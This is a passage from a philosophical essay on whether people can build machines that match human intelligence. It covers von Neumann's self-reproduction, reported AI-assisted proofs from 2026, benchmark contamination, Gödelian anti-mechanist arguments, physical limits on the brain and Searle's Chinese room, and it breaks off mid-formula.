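A defender of the causal principle will point out that someone had to write the description of D, and von Neumann accepted that a description is as complex as the thing it describes. But he also considered random changes to the tape. A change in the part describing A, B or C will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce. A change in the part describing D gives the offspring a slightly different device, D′, which all its descendants inherit even though nobody wrote its description. Most such changes will be harmful, but if a few are improvements and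 the improved machines leave more descendants, the line can gain abilities that neither the first machine nor its designer had. This shows that a builder need not be more complicated than what it builds, but not how long it would take to reach anything like human intelligence.

Von Neumann thought that machines with more than some minimum number of parts could make others as complex as themselves or more so. Below that minimum, each generation would be simpler than the last. His design shows why, since a machine too small to hold a constructor, a copier and a controller can't pass on the ability to build. He had no good estimate of the minimum but guessed that it was in the millions for very simple parts. The one version he worked out in detail, on a grid of cells, needed about 200,000 cells for the machine and its tape, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995. *The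 Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later supported his idea of a threshold with a mathematical theory in which machines usually make simpler ones but a threshold exists.

People are complex enough to have children, but they may not be intelligent enough to build minds like their own. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) observes that chimpanzees will never create a chimpanzee-level AI, and that humans might likewise be unable to create a human-level one. When Hall was writing, programs designed to improve themselves had always stalled early, and many researchers dismissed the idea of unlimited self-improvement as the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall counters that the scientific community keeps learning things that no individual could. Matching human intelligence requires only that a maker produce an equal, and Hall points out that a maker who can do this may still be unable to start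 an endless series of improvements.

### What the maker supplies

A maker can give a machine abilities that the maker lacks by supplying a way to generate possible answers and a test to check them. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 is tedious by hand, though checking an answer takes one multiplication. A programmer who doesn't know the answer can write a program that tries each number in turn and soon finds 83 × 97.

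A program that learns changes itself as well as finding answers. AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing millions of games against itself, with a reward for winning and a penalty for losing. Its developers didn't have to know which moves were good, because the rules determine who has won.

Evolution can do something similar. In 1959 and 1960 Nils Aall Barricelli, a pioneer of computer evolution, ran experiments with groups of numbers that copied themselves along a strip of computer memory. When two groups tried to occupy the same place, they played a small game called Tac Tix for it, using strategies encoded in their numbers. According to *From Idea to Reality*, the proportion of groups playing with some skill rose in several runs, though the results were inconsistent and a parasite disrupted the improvement in at least one run.

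In all these cases the maker supplied a great deal. Dembski objects that AlphaZero depended on a game that a computer can represent neatly, with clear measures of good and bad play. Barricelli's critics similarly objected that a game fixed in advance left his organisms too little room to evolve. These are fair points about how independent the products were, but they don't show that the makers already had the ability. The rules of chess fit on a page, and in principle they determine the best move in every position. If supplying the rules counts as supplying grandmaster play, then every beginner who knows the rules "contains" grandmaster play, and the causal principle no longer sets a useful limit on what people can make.

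The objection is stronger when the maker supplies data. A language model is trained on text by a vast number of people, so it could contain more knowledge than any of its engineers and still contain nothing that somebody hadn't written down. However, facts from different authors can together imply something that none of them noticed, and a system that draws the inference produces something that wasn't in the text.

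People also get their goals, data and ways of learning from elsewhere. Dembski grants that Isaac Newton surpassed his teacher, Isaac Barrow, but explains that a student brings talents the teacher didn't contribute. A machine's makers supply everything it starts with, but they don't contribute what it then learns from a million games either.

### The evidence in late 2026

The clearest cases of machines going beyond their makers are now in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks and produced about 17 million lines of Lean, a language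 that lets a computer check each step of a proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

In a letter quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that he had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the corresponding real one. From there Claude "far outpaced" him. He does not yet understand all of the argument, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human fully does. So makers need not understand everything their product does. The proof is less clear evidence of what a machine can do alone, because an expert chose the direction.

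Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s, as the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The question concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For large grids, the minus signs make shortcuts possible, so computers can find determinants quickly. The proofs show that permanents have no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Both proofs come with versions that Lean can check.

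If the axioms of mathematics contained these proofs all along, they also contained every theorem that a human has ever proved.

Matching human intelligence means being able to do every intellectual task, though, and current models are unreliable at some easy ones. Models showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 short-answer questions about visual tasks that people find easy, from reading text in images to visual tracking. An earlier test, MMVP, also identified visual patterns that give current models trouble. Both tests concern perception, so they don't measure how often models fail at other everyday tasks. Even so, these failures mean that the models did not yet match people on every task. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and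 still struggle to plan a wedding.

The causal principle would not lead one to expect this unevenness. If machines received a reduced share of their makers' abilities, they should be worst at what their makers can't do. Instead, some models fail at visual tasks that their makers find easy, while another helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which its makers couldn't have proved themselves.

### Contaminated benchmarks and new proofs

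Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AI's high test scores are poor evidence of general ability. One of their main reasons is contamination, which happens when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems taken from public software projects. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The audit also found that models from several companies could reproduce some official solutions from memory. Leading models scored about 23% on a newer test that used private code, compared with more than 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified.

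The evidence is mixed, as Landgrebe and Smith partly acknowledge. The newer test was also harder, so contamination explains only some of the gap. Some of the flawed problems rejected correct solutions, which would make scores too low. Landgrebe and Smith also concede that although a compromised test can't establish the ability, it doesn't show that the ability is absent.

Training-data contamination can't explain a new proof, because a model can't memorise a proof that nobody has written. The closest thing to an existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a separate, unfinished draft of more than 900 pages by the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo, which became public only hours after Alpöge's announcement. Claude presumably trained on a great deal of earlier mathematics, and Alpöge describes the new argument as a descendant of one that Stepanov used on a related problem, but human mathematicians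 also build on earlier work.

Landgrebe and Smith also appeal to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. A company can train a model to score well on an exam without giving it the skill the exam was meant to test. This is much harder with a formal proof. The checkers confirmed that the statement proved was the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof relied on no extra assumptions, so passing the check meant proving the hypothesis.

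In the same paper, dated 9 October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith predicted that tests with fresh material would show that machines cannot cope with sequences of symbols absent from their training. Six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude produced 17 million lines of such sequences, so the prediction looks wrong, at least in mathematics. A proof in Lean does not test Landgrebe and Smith's main argument, which concerns open and changing environments, such as a conversation, where the rules are not fixed and no program can certify that an answer is right.

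## Whether human thought exceeds every finite machine

The third line of the argument from finitude is that human intelligence lacks a limit that every machine has. Descartes gave an early reason to believe this in Part Five of his *Discourse on the Method*. He thought a mechanical monkey could pass for a real one, but two tests would always expose a mechanical person. The machine might utter words, but it couldn't arrange them to answer whatever anyone said to it, which even the dullest people can do. It might also do many things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others because it would rely on a special arrangement of parts for each action rather than on reason, which he called a universal instrument.

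Descartes concluded that it was "morally" impossible for a machine to hold enough arrangements for all the situations of a life. He meant impossible for practical purposes, which is a weaker claim than impossible in principle. In 1936 Turing removed most of the difficulty by describing a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and then does what that machine would do. A new task requires a new description but no new parts. Machines can also have more arrangements than Descartes supposed. Three hundred two-way switches have about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> settings, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Abramson (2011), in *Descartes’ influence on Turing*, argues that Turing probably knew of Descartes's language test, which resembles the conversational test Turing proposed for machines.

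A universal machine can follow any procedure that someone can write down. Descartes's objection therefore holds only if reason can do something that no such procedure could do. Some philosophers and mathematicians have thought that a theorem of Gödel's proves that it can.

### How a Gödel sentence works

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so explicit that a machine could check any proof in it. The standard system for whole numbers is Peano arithmetic. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Gödel showed that every consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic fails to prove some true statement about whole numbers. He constructed such a statement in four steps.

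1. Give each symbol a number, and combine these into one number for each formula. If "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2, the formula 0 = 0 gets the number 2<sup>1</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup> × 5<sup>1</sup> = 90. Proofs are lists of formulas, so they get numbers too.
2. Because checking a proof is mechanical, "*p* is the number of a proof of formula *q*" describes an arithmetical relation between *p* and *q*. The system can therefore express it.
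3. Write a formula with a gap for a number *n*. It means that no proof exists of the statement one gets by taking formula *n* and putting *n* into its gap.
4. This formula has a number of its own. Put that number into the gap. The result, G, is true exactly if the system contains no proof of G.

If the system proved G, some number would encode the proof. The system could check that number and so prove that G has a proof. That statement is the negation of G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove G, which means G is true.

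G is an ordinary mathematical statement. Krajewski (2020) explains in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem* that it is equivalent to a claim that a particular equation has no whole-number solutions. Mathematicians call these Diophantine equations. A simpler example is *x*<sup>2</sup> = 2*y*<sup>2</sup>, which no pair of positive whole numbers satisfies.

Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. A stronger system often can prove it. For example, second-order arithmetic proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but can't prove its own consistency. People can keep moving to stronger systems in this way, which can seem to show that no single system contains everything people can prove.

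### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from the theorem. In a 1951 lecture at Brown University (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kurt Gödel*), he claimed that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are Diophantine problems that no human proof could ever solve. He meant a Turing machine by "finite machine".

His argument begins by supposing that some machine lists exactly the arithmetical statements that people could prove with endless time and paper, and that all of these are true. The list is then consistent, so the machine's Gödel sentence is true and is not on the list. Since the list contains everything people can prove, they can't prove that sentence, and the matching equation is a problem they can never solve. So if a machine equals the mind in arithmetic, some problems are absolutely unsolvable. Both halves could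 also be true, because a mind might surpass every machine and still have problems it could never solve.

Gödel was convinced that the mind surpasses machines and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable. But he admitted that the theorem does not rule out a machine that produces all the mathematics people find evident. If such a machine existed, people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produces is correct. They would wrongly believe their minds were inexhaustible because they could not understand how their minds work.

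Later logicians confirmed that Gödel was right to stop at the disjunction. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) derives it from axioms for arithmetic, truth and what an idealised human mind can prove. William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson worked out how these axioms bear on three claims that someone who thinks the mind is a machine might make.

| Claim | Consistent with the axioms? |
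|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what the mind can prove | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that some machine does this | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that the mind knows does this | No (Reinhardt) |

The last two claims differ because a person can know that some raffle ticket will win without knowing which one. Similarly, the idealised mind could know that it is a Turing machine without knowing which one. Koellner concludes that nobody can prove from these axioms that the mind surpasses machines, even though the axioms are generous to the mind. They assume it knows every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe.

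Some logicians think even the disjunction claims too much. Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel’s Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose’s Theses*, objects that it treats "everything people can prove" as a definite collection, although mathematicians disagree about what counts as a proof. Nearly all mathematicians from the ancient Greeks to Gauss rejected proofs that used completed infinities, which Gödel used without hesitation. Avron's objection does not help the argument from finitude, because if there is no definite collection of things people can prove, nobody can show that people can prove more than a machine can.

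### Lucas's argument

The British philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to prove the half that Gödel had left unproved. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), he wrote that Gödel's theorem "seems to me to prove that Mechanism is false". He argued that any machine that can produce arithmetic corresponds to a formal system, because it has finitely many parts and types of operation. The machine can't produce that system's Gödel sentence, but Lucas held that we can see the sentence is true, so we can do something the machine can't.

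A programmer could add a machine's unprovable Gödel sentence as a new axiom. Lucas replied that this creates a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. He was right, but the new machine can prove the old sentence, so for every Gödel sentence there is some machine that can prove it. Turing made this point in 1950 when he wrote that there was no question of "triumphing simultaneously over all machines". Even if Lucas's argument worked, it would show a different failure in each machine without identifying any single task at which they all fail.

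The argument's main weakness is the claim that we can see that the Gödel sentence is true. Gödel's proof shows that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can usually prove that conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, we also have to know that the system is consistent, which can be extremely hard to find out. Koellner's example is Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom, a system that is consistent only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was, and they could have found out only by working on the hypothesis itself, not by thinking about Gödel's proof from outside the system.

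Lucas answered that he was describing a kind of game in which a mechanist names a machine as the equal of the human mind and must vouch for its consistency, since no inconsistent machine could be a serious candidate. Lucas then produces the machine's Gödel sentence. This works against a mechanist who names a machine and guarantees its consistency, but a mechanist doesn't have to do either. Krajewski points out that no mechanical procedure can list all and only the consistent machines. Requiring mechanists always to choose from that list would assume that they have the non-mechanical insight Lucas was trying to prove exists.

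The same problem arises for people. Suppose someone gave a rigorous proof that human mathematical reasoning is consistent. It should be possible to formalise the proof, so a machine with only that part of our reasoning could prove its own consistency. By the second theorem, that machine would be inconsistent, and so would we. So even if we are consistent, we can't rigorously prove it, a result Krajewski calls Gödel's Unknowability Thesis. He admits that it depends on two assumptions, that every fully precise proof can be formalised and that "I am consistent" has an adequate translation into arithmetic. Neither is certain, but Lucas can't take it for granted that people know they are consistent.

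According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas suggested that we may have to assume we are consistent in order to think at all. Even if he is right, that assumption could be false.

### Human error

People contradict themselves, in mathematics as elsewhere. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it helped get him elected to the Royal Society. Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built a system that turned out to be inconsistent.

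Gödel's theorem assumes consistency, and a single contradiction violates that assumption. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so Charlesworth (2016), in *A Theorem about Computationalism and “Absolute” Truth*, calls consistency an "extremely brittle" assumption. His example is a colleague who once said that 91 is a prime and later said that it isn't. It follows logically that 4 is a prime, but nobody would conclude that the colleague believes this. Lucas used the fact that people who contradict themselves don't go on to believe everything to defend his argument. He argued that human contradictions are mistakes rather than policies, which we try to correct when we notice them, while an inconsistent machine would assert both halves of a contradiction.

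But a machine doesn't have to be like that. A program can also withdraw something it claimed to have proved, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam observed that Gödel's theorem does not apply to programs that do this. In some logics, a contradiction doesn't imply everything, and an inconsistency may be so hard to derive that it never causes trouble. More generally, Turing said in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". The theorem limits machines that never contradict themselves. It is unfair to compare them with ordinary mathematicians, who make mistakes, and there are no infallible mathematicians to compare them with.

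### Turning the argument on its user

Lucas cannot consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", because he would contradict himself by doing so. The sentence is therefore true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently say so. The philosopher C. Whiteley devised a version of this example in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply to Lucas that compared his original argument to a conjuring trick. Lucas can't assert the sentence because it is about him, not because he is less intelligent than his readers. A machine's trouble with its own Gödel sentence may be no more significant.

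Krajewski has a stronger version, which applies to anyone with a mechanical method that supplies, for every consistent machine, a sentence the machine can't prove. The sentence need not be true. Krajewski shows that the method's answers, taken together, are inconsistent. Suppose they were consistent. Because the method is mechanical, some machine could list all its answers. That machine would be consistent, so the method would have to supply a sentence missing from the machine's list. But the list contains every sentence the method supplies, which is a contradiction.

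Lucas could answer the objection by saying that his method is not mechanical, and he did say something similar. He distinguished a precise form of the argument from a looser style of reasoning that an intelligent mind could apply but nobody could program. Such a style may exist, but if Lucas has to assume that it does, his argument no longer shows that people can do what machines can't.

Krajewski also imagines robots that evolve on the moon for many generations until one of them, Luke, has exactly Lucas's mathematical abilities. No human could read Luke's program well enough to find his Gödel sentence and establish that it is true. Luke could use Lucas's argument to try to refute Lucas's claim to be his equal, and he would be as confident as Lucas but have no better reason to be.

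The logician Emil Post, an early user of the argument, wrote in 1941 that it does not show that man isn't a machine, only that "man cannot construct a machine which can do all the thinking he can". This conclusion comes close to the argument from finitude, since it concerns what people can build rather than what they are. But it is still too strong, because the theorem is compatible with the possibility that people could build such a machine without being able to prove it is their equal. Gödel later told the philosopher Hao Wang that a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might be discovered empirically. Engineers who train a program until it works, without first proving what it will do, could make that kind of discovery.

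### Penrose's new argument

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he gave a new version meant to avoid the question of how we know a machine is consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy bases its account on a summary by the philosopher David Chalmers.

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning.
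2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. So F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the added statement that I am F. Given line 1, F′ is sound too.
4. So I know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. But F′ can't prove that sentence, although it is supposed to capture my reasoning.
6. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

Penrose infers F's soundness from his own, so he doesn't have to inspect F. This improves on Lucas's argument, but the whole argument now depends on line 2. Using reasoning like that behind the Unknowability Thesis, Chalmers found that the claim to know one's own soundness leads to a contradiction by itself. If the contradiction arises whether or not a person is a machine, it isn't evidence that the person is not a machine.

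Penrose accepted that mathematicians make mistakes, but he distinguished their mistakes from the results they regard as "unassailably" true. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found this distinction too vague, and noted that competent mathematicians accepted Kempe's flawed proof for eleven years. Penrose also thought it absurd that mathematicians might follow a procedure too obscure for them to verify. He wrote that the idea "flies in the face of what mathematics is all about", since mathematics proceeds by simple and obvious steps.

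This confuses the steps in a proof with the process that finds them. Putnam complained that Penrose had overlooked the possibility that someone could have a complete printout of a program equal to the mind and still be unable to tell whether it was consistent. That would have sounded far-fetched in 1994, but the developers of the models behind the recent AI-written proofs are in a similar position, since they have every number in the program and can't tell from them what it will prove.

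### Schlereth's Infinite Choice Barrier

In 2025 Max Schlereth argued, without using Gödel sentences, that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because of what he called the Infinite Choice Barrier. He considered an algorithm that must choose answers in an infinite space of problems, where each problem has a best answer and each worse answer has a measurable error. He claimed that for any size of error, the algorithm will make an error at least that large on some problem.

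Schlereth relied on Rice's theorem, which is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial kind of behaviour. He inferred that because no algorithm can decide whether a program's answers are always nearly optimal, no program can always give nearly optimal answers. This doesn't follow. For example, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it always prints zero, but it is easy to write a program that always prints zero.

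The conclusion may nevertheless be true of some problem spaces. Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm correctly answers every question of the form "will this program ever stop?". But people can't answer all those questions either, so a machine doesn't have to do so to match human intelligence. To use Turing's theorem to distinguish people from machines, Schlereth would have to show that people avoid the errors machines make, but he accepted that people who decide such questions may be wrong.

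He thought that people nevertheless have an advantage, because they invent new concepts while an algorithm has a fixed set of symbols and rules. His example was Einstein's relative time, which he thought no system confined to Newtonian concepts could reach. But a fixed set of symbols can express new concepts. Einstein introduced the theory in ordinary German and existing mathematics, and a computer can store his paper as zeros and ones. A program can also write and run new programs with different rules while its own basic rules stay fixed. Einstein had an idea that most physicists with the same training didn't have, but this doesn't show that the process by which he had it was beyond computation.

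Schlereth also argued that learning breaks down where extreme events are so common that an average doesn't exist. Suppose the chance of a loss greater than *x* pounds is 1/*x*, for every *x* of at least 1. The average loss is infinite, so nobody can estimate it from past losses. But half of all losses are below £2, and both an insurer and a program could learn that. The infinite average is as much of a problem for people as for machines.

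### What the argument would imply about brains

If the brain is a finite machine, a proof that the mind surpasses every such machine would show that it surpasses the brain as well as computers. Gödel concluded that the brain's workings could not fully explain the mind's, because as far as he could tell the brain was a finite machine made of neurons and their connections. He told Wang it was a "prejudice of our time" to believe that there is no mind separate from matter. He thought science might refute this belief, perhaps by finding too few nerve cells to account for what the mind does.

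In *On mind & Turing's machines*, Sieg (2006) identifies three assumptions behind Gödel's argument from the incompleteness theorem that the mind exceeds the brain: the mind can solve every Diophantine problem, brains are finite machines, and finite machines are Turing machines. All three are open to dispute. The first rests on little more than optimism about reason. Gödel hoped that mathematicians could keep finding stronger axioms about infinite sets by a systematic but non-mechanical process, though he conceded that nobody had yet defined such a process precisely.

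Sieg questions the other two assumptions. He doubts that a brain has a fixed structure and program, as a particular Turing machine does. He also asks why "the human mind", which for Gödel was more than any individual's mind, should be realised in any particular brain. These are good questions, but neither shows that the mind exceeds every finite machine. A universal machine can keep a program on its tape and rewrite it as it runs, and a thousand finite machines exchanging messages form one larger finite machine.

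Avron argues that there is excellent evidence that Turing machines can carry out every step-by-step procedure, but that this doesn't show they can compute whatever any physical object does. Gödel needs this second claim to extend his argument from Turing machines to brains. Penrose agreed that the second claim doesn't follow from the first, and built on this by proposing that the brain uses physics that no computer can reproduce.

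The Gödelian argument therefore gives little support to the view that people are both wholly physical and superior to all possible machines. If the brain is a finite machine, a mind that exceeds finite machines is not just a brain, and physicalism is false. Neurons would then have no advantage over silicon, since neither would explain what people can do. If the brain is not a finite machine, the advantage comes from some property of matter, and the argument gives no reason why builders could not use that property too.

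### A ceiling on the brain's information

Physics gives an independent reason to think that the brain is finite. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on how much information a region can contain. For a system with total energy *E* that fits inside a sphere of radius *R*, the number of bits is at most

2π*RE* / (ħ*c* ln 2),

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. If nearly all the energy is in the system's mass *m*, then *E* = *mc*<sup>2</sup>, and the limit is about 2.58 × 10<sup>43</sup> × *m* × *R*, with the mass in kilograms and the radius in metres. A brain of 1.5 kilograms within a radius of about 6.7 centimetres gives

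2.58 × 10<sup>43</sup> × 1.5 × 0.067 ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits.

A system that holds 2.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits of information has at most 2 to the power 2.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> distinguishable states. That number is finite, though it has about 8 × 10<sup>41</sup> digits. Turing's figure for the number of states of the Manchester computer had only about 50,000 digits.

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate of the brain's memory. It covers every possible arrangement of that much energy in that much space, almost none of which would contain a brain. If a brain has 10<sup>14</sup> connections between neurons and each stores 10 bits, they store 10<sup>15</sup> bits, and the bound is more than a billion billion billion times larger.

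The calculation also treats the brain as a complete system at one moment, so it doesn't limit how much information passes through the brain in a lifetime. It assumes that gravity within the system is weak, which is certainly true of a brain. Bekenstein derived the bound by arguing that an object that broke it could fall into a black hole and reduce the total entropy, a measure of disorder that should never fall. Physicists disputed that derivation, but Horacio Casini proved a version of the bound from quantum field theory in 2008. The bound applies only to what is physically inside the sphere, so someone who believes in an immaterial intellect can accept the figure for the brain and deny that it limits the mind.

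For physicalists, limits on the information a person can take in and produce weaken Lucas's conclusion. The philosopher David Boyer argued that any person's lifetime output is finite, so someone could program a machine to reproduce it. Lucas replied that a recording is not enough, since the question is whether a machine could copy a living person who has not yet decided what to do. But if people can distinguish only finitely many situations in a lifetime, a finite table could list how the person would respond to every possible sequence of them.

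No one could build the table. There are about 10<sup>148</sup> ways to type a hundred characters on a keyboard with thirty keys, so even a table for very short messages would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. The table shows only that no theorem about computability rules out such a machine, and it leaves open whether one of reasonable size could do the same work.

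### Continuous quantities and noise

Voltages and chemical concentrations in the brain seem to vary smoothly, while a digital computer switches between separate states. Because infinitely many values lie between any two voltages, some people have thought that a brain can hold infinitely more information than a computer.

Turing discussed this objection in 1950. He granted that a digital machine couldn't predict exactly what a continuous one would do, but thought an interrogator couldn't exploit the difference. His example was the differential analyser, a non-digital calculating machine. Asked for the value of π, it would give a slightly different answer each time. A digital computer could imitate it by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities.

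The imitation works because the analyser's further decimal places are noise. Noise also limits how much information a neuron's voltage can carry, much as the observer's eyesight limited how much the forearm could signal. If the voltage ranges over 100 millivolts and random fluctuations blur it by about 1 millivolt, it has about 100 distinguishable levels, or 6.6 bits. If the noise were a thousand times weaker, there would be about 100,000 levels, which is still only 16.6 bits. Each extra bit requires halving the noise, so infinitely many bits would require no noise, but the constant motion of molecules in a warm brain produces plenty of it.

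In 1994 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that idealised neural networks can compute things that no Turing machine can if the strengths of their connections are real numbers with infinitely many meaningful digits. The extra power comes from answers encoded in those digits. In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen showed that arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce such analogue systems to the power of finite-state machines, which are weaker than Turing machines. So continuous quantities could make the brain more powerful than digital computers only if it used them with unlimited precision, and there is no sign that it does.

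### Pen and paper

A finite-state machine can't multiply numbers of any length, because the working eventually takes more memory than it has. A person multiplying in their head has the same limit, but can continue with a pencil and enough paper. As Sieg explains, Turing arrived at his machine by analysing a human being who calculates by rule, taking in only a few symbols at a time and writing the results down. The tape of a Turing machine takes the place of the paper.

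A notebook therefore lets a person do things their brain can't do alone, and an added disk does the same for a processor. As with the odometer, the comparison is fair only if both have the extra storage or neither does.

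## The reply from shared matter

Defenders of the reply from shared matter think machine builders could in principle use whatever gives brains their abilities. The reply has four lines when every premise is stated.

1. Physical facts fix how intelligent a person is.
2. The laws of nature don't reserve any arrangement of matter for things that are born.
3. So people could in principle make an artefact with the same physical arrangement as an intelligent person.
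4. That artefact would be as intelligent as the person.

Most people who accept line 1 are physicalists, but people can accept it without being physicalists. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks that consciousness is something over and above the physical facts, but that laws of nature connect the two. On a view like that, anyone who reproduced a person's physical state would also reproduce their mental state. The relevant facts may extend beyond the brain. Some philosophers think that what a thought is about depends on the thinker's past. If so, an accidental duplicate such as Swampman might not have thoughts about anything, because it has no past, but a builder could give an artefact a past by raising it.

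Chemistry supports line 2. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler converted a salt in his laboratory into urea, a compound chemists knew from urine. Urea made in a flask behaves exactly like urea made in a liver because the molecule is the same, and no known law of physics depends on where a molecule came from.

Line 3 doesn't quite follow from line 2, since the laws might allow an arrangement that no builder could ever reach. But there is at least one way to make a human brain, because embryos grow them. They do so without a plan that lists every connection. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of four kinds, so it carries at most about 6 billion bits, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. A builder therefore wouldn't have to place every molecule. It would be enough to start the right process of growth, keep it going, and then teach the result for many years.

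The reply doesn't require substrate independence. The artefact has both the material and the organisation of a person, so it doesn't matter which of them is responsible for intelligence. Someone who believes that only living cells can think has as much reason to accept the reply as someone who believes that silicon could think too.

### Why the same atoms are not enough

"The same matter" can mean several things, and only some of them support the conclusion.

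| What the artefact shares with a person | Example | Does equal intelligence follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic particles | A brick | No |
| Chemical elements in the same amounts | A bucket of water, carbon and salts | No |
| Kinds of living cell | Neurons in a dish | Only with enough cells, connected in the right way |
| The whole arrangement, molecule for molecule | A complete physical copy | Yes, if physical facts fix intelligence |
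| Functional organisation, in another material | A silicon brain | Only with substrate independence |

Sharing matter with a brain isn't enough to make a computer intelligent, since potatoes also consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Even the right molecules in roughly the right places may not be enough. A patient under a general anaesthetic has almost exactly the same atoms as ten minutes earlier, in almost the same positions, but can't add two and two because the drug has changed how the parts of the brain affect each other.

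The reply is therefore safest when the copy is most complete. Nobody knows which features of a brain matter for intelligence, so a builder would have to reproduce every feature to be sure of including the essential ones.

### Searle on causal powers

Searle offers the strongest support for the reply because he rejects the usual reason for expecting machines to think. In *Can Computers Think?* he imagines someone who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but doesn't understand a word of them. Searle argues that a computer running the same program would understand no more, since it has nothing the person lacks.

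He puts the general argument in four premises.

1. Brains cause minds.
2. Syntax, the formal structure of symbols, is not enough for semantics, their meaning.
3. A program's formal structure defines it entirely.
4. Minds have contents with meaning.

From lines 2, 3 and 4 he concludes that no program is enough by itself to give a system a mind. From line 1 he concludes that anything else that caused a mind would need causal powers at least equivalent to the brain's. Similarly, he says, if a petrol engine drives a car at seventy-five miles an hour, a diesel engine that does the same must be at least as powerful.

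Searle starts from a premise close to that of the reply from shared matter and draws the same conclusion. He asks whether an artefact could think if it were designed to be molecule-for-molecule indistinguishable from a human being. He says the answer is in principle "trivially yes", because "if you can duplicate the causes, you can presumably duplicate the effects". He calls such a machine a surrogate human being. He also allows that quite different chemistry might produce a mind, and thinks only experiment could settle whether it does.

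Many philosophers think Searle is wrong about programs. A common objection is that the whole system of person, rule book and baskets understands Chinese, even though the person doesn't. Searle replies that the system has no more access to the meanings than the person has. The reply from shared matter doesn't depend on who is right, because a copied brain would understand Chinese in either case. If Searle is wrong, a programmed computer might understand it too.

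When Searle grants that a molecular copy would think, he is granting that it would really understand, not just that it could do intellectual tasks. He assumed from the start that the program in the room could converse as well as a native speaker, and denied only that it would understand.

Searle doesn't identify which of the brain's powers matter, and this weakens his position. A brain can conduct electricity, consume sugar and produce heat, but an artificial mind presumably needn't do all of these, just as an artificial heart only has to pump. Without a list of the essential powers, Searle's test gives a clear answer for a complete copy of the brain but not for a partial copy or a device made of something else.

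### Penrose's new physics

Someone might object that brains use physics that no machine has. Penrose, who argued from Gödel's theorem that understanding is not computation, thinks they do. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have developed a theory of where this physics operates.

The theory starts from a puzzle about quantum mechanics. A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being here and being there, but anyone who measures it finds it in only one place. The standard theory gives the probability of each result without explaining how one of them comes about. Penrose proposes that gravity ends superpositions without any need for a measurement. In his account a superposition lasts for a time of about

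*t* = ħ / *E*<sub>G</sub>,

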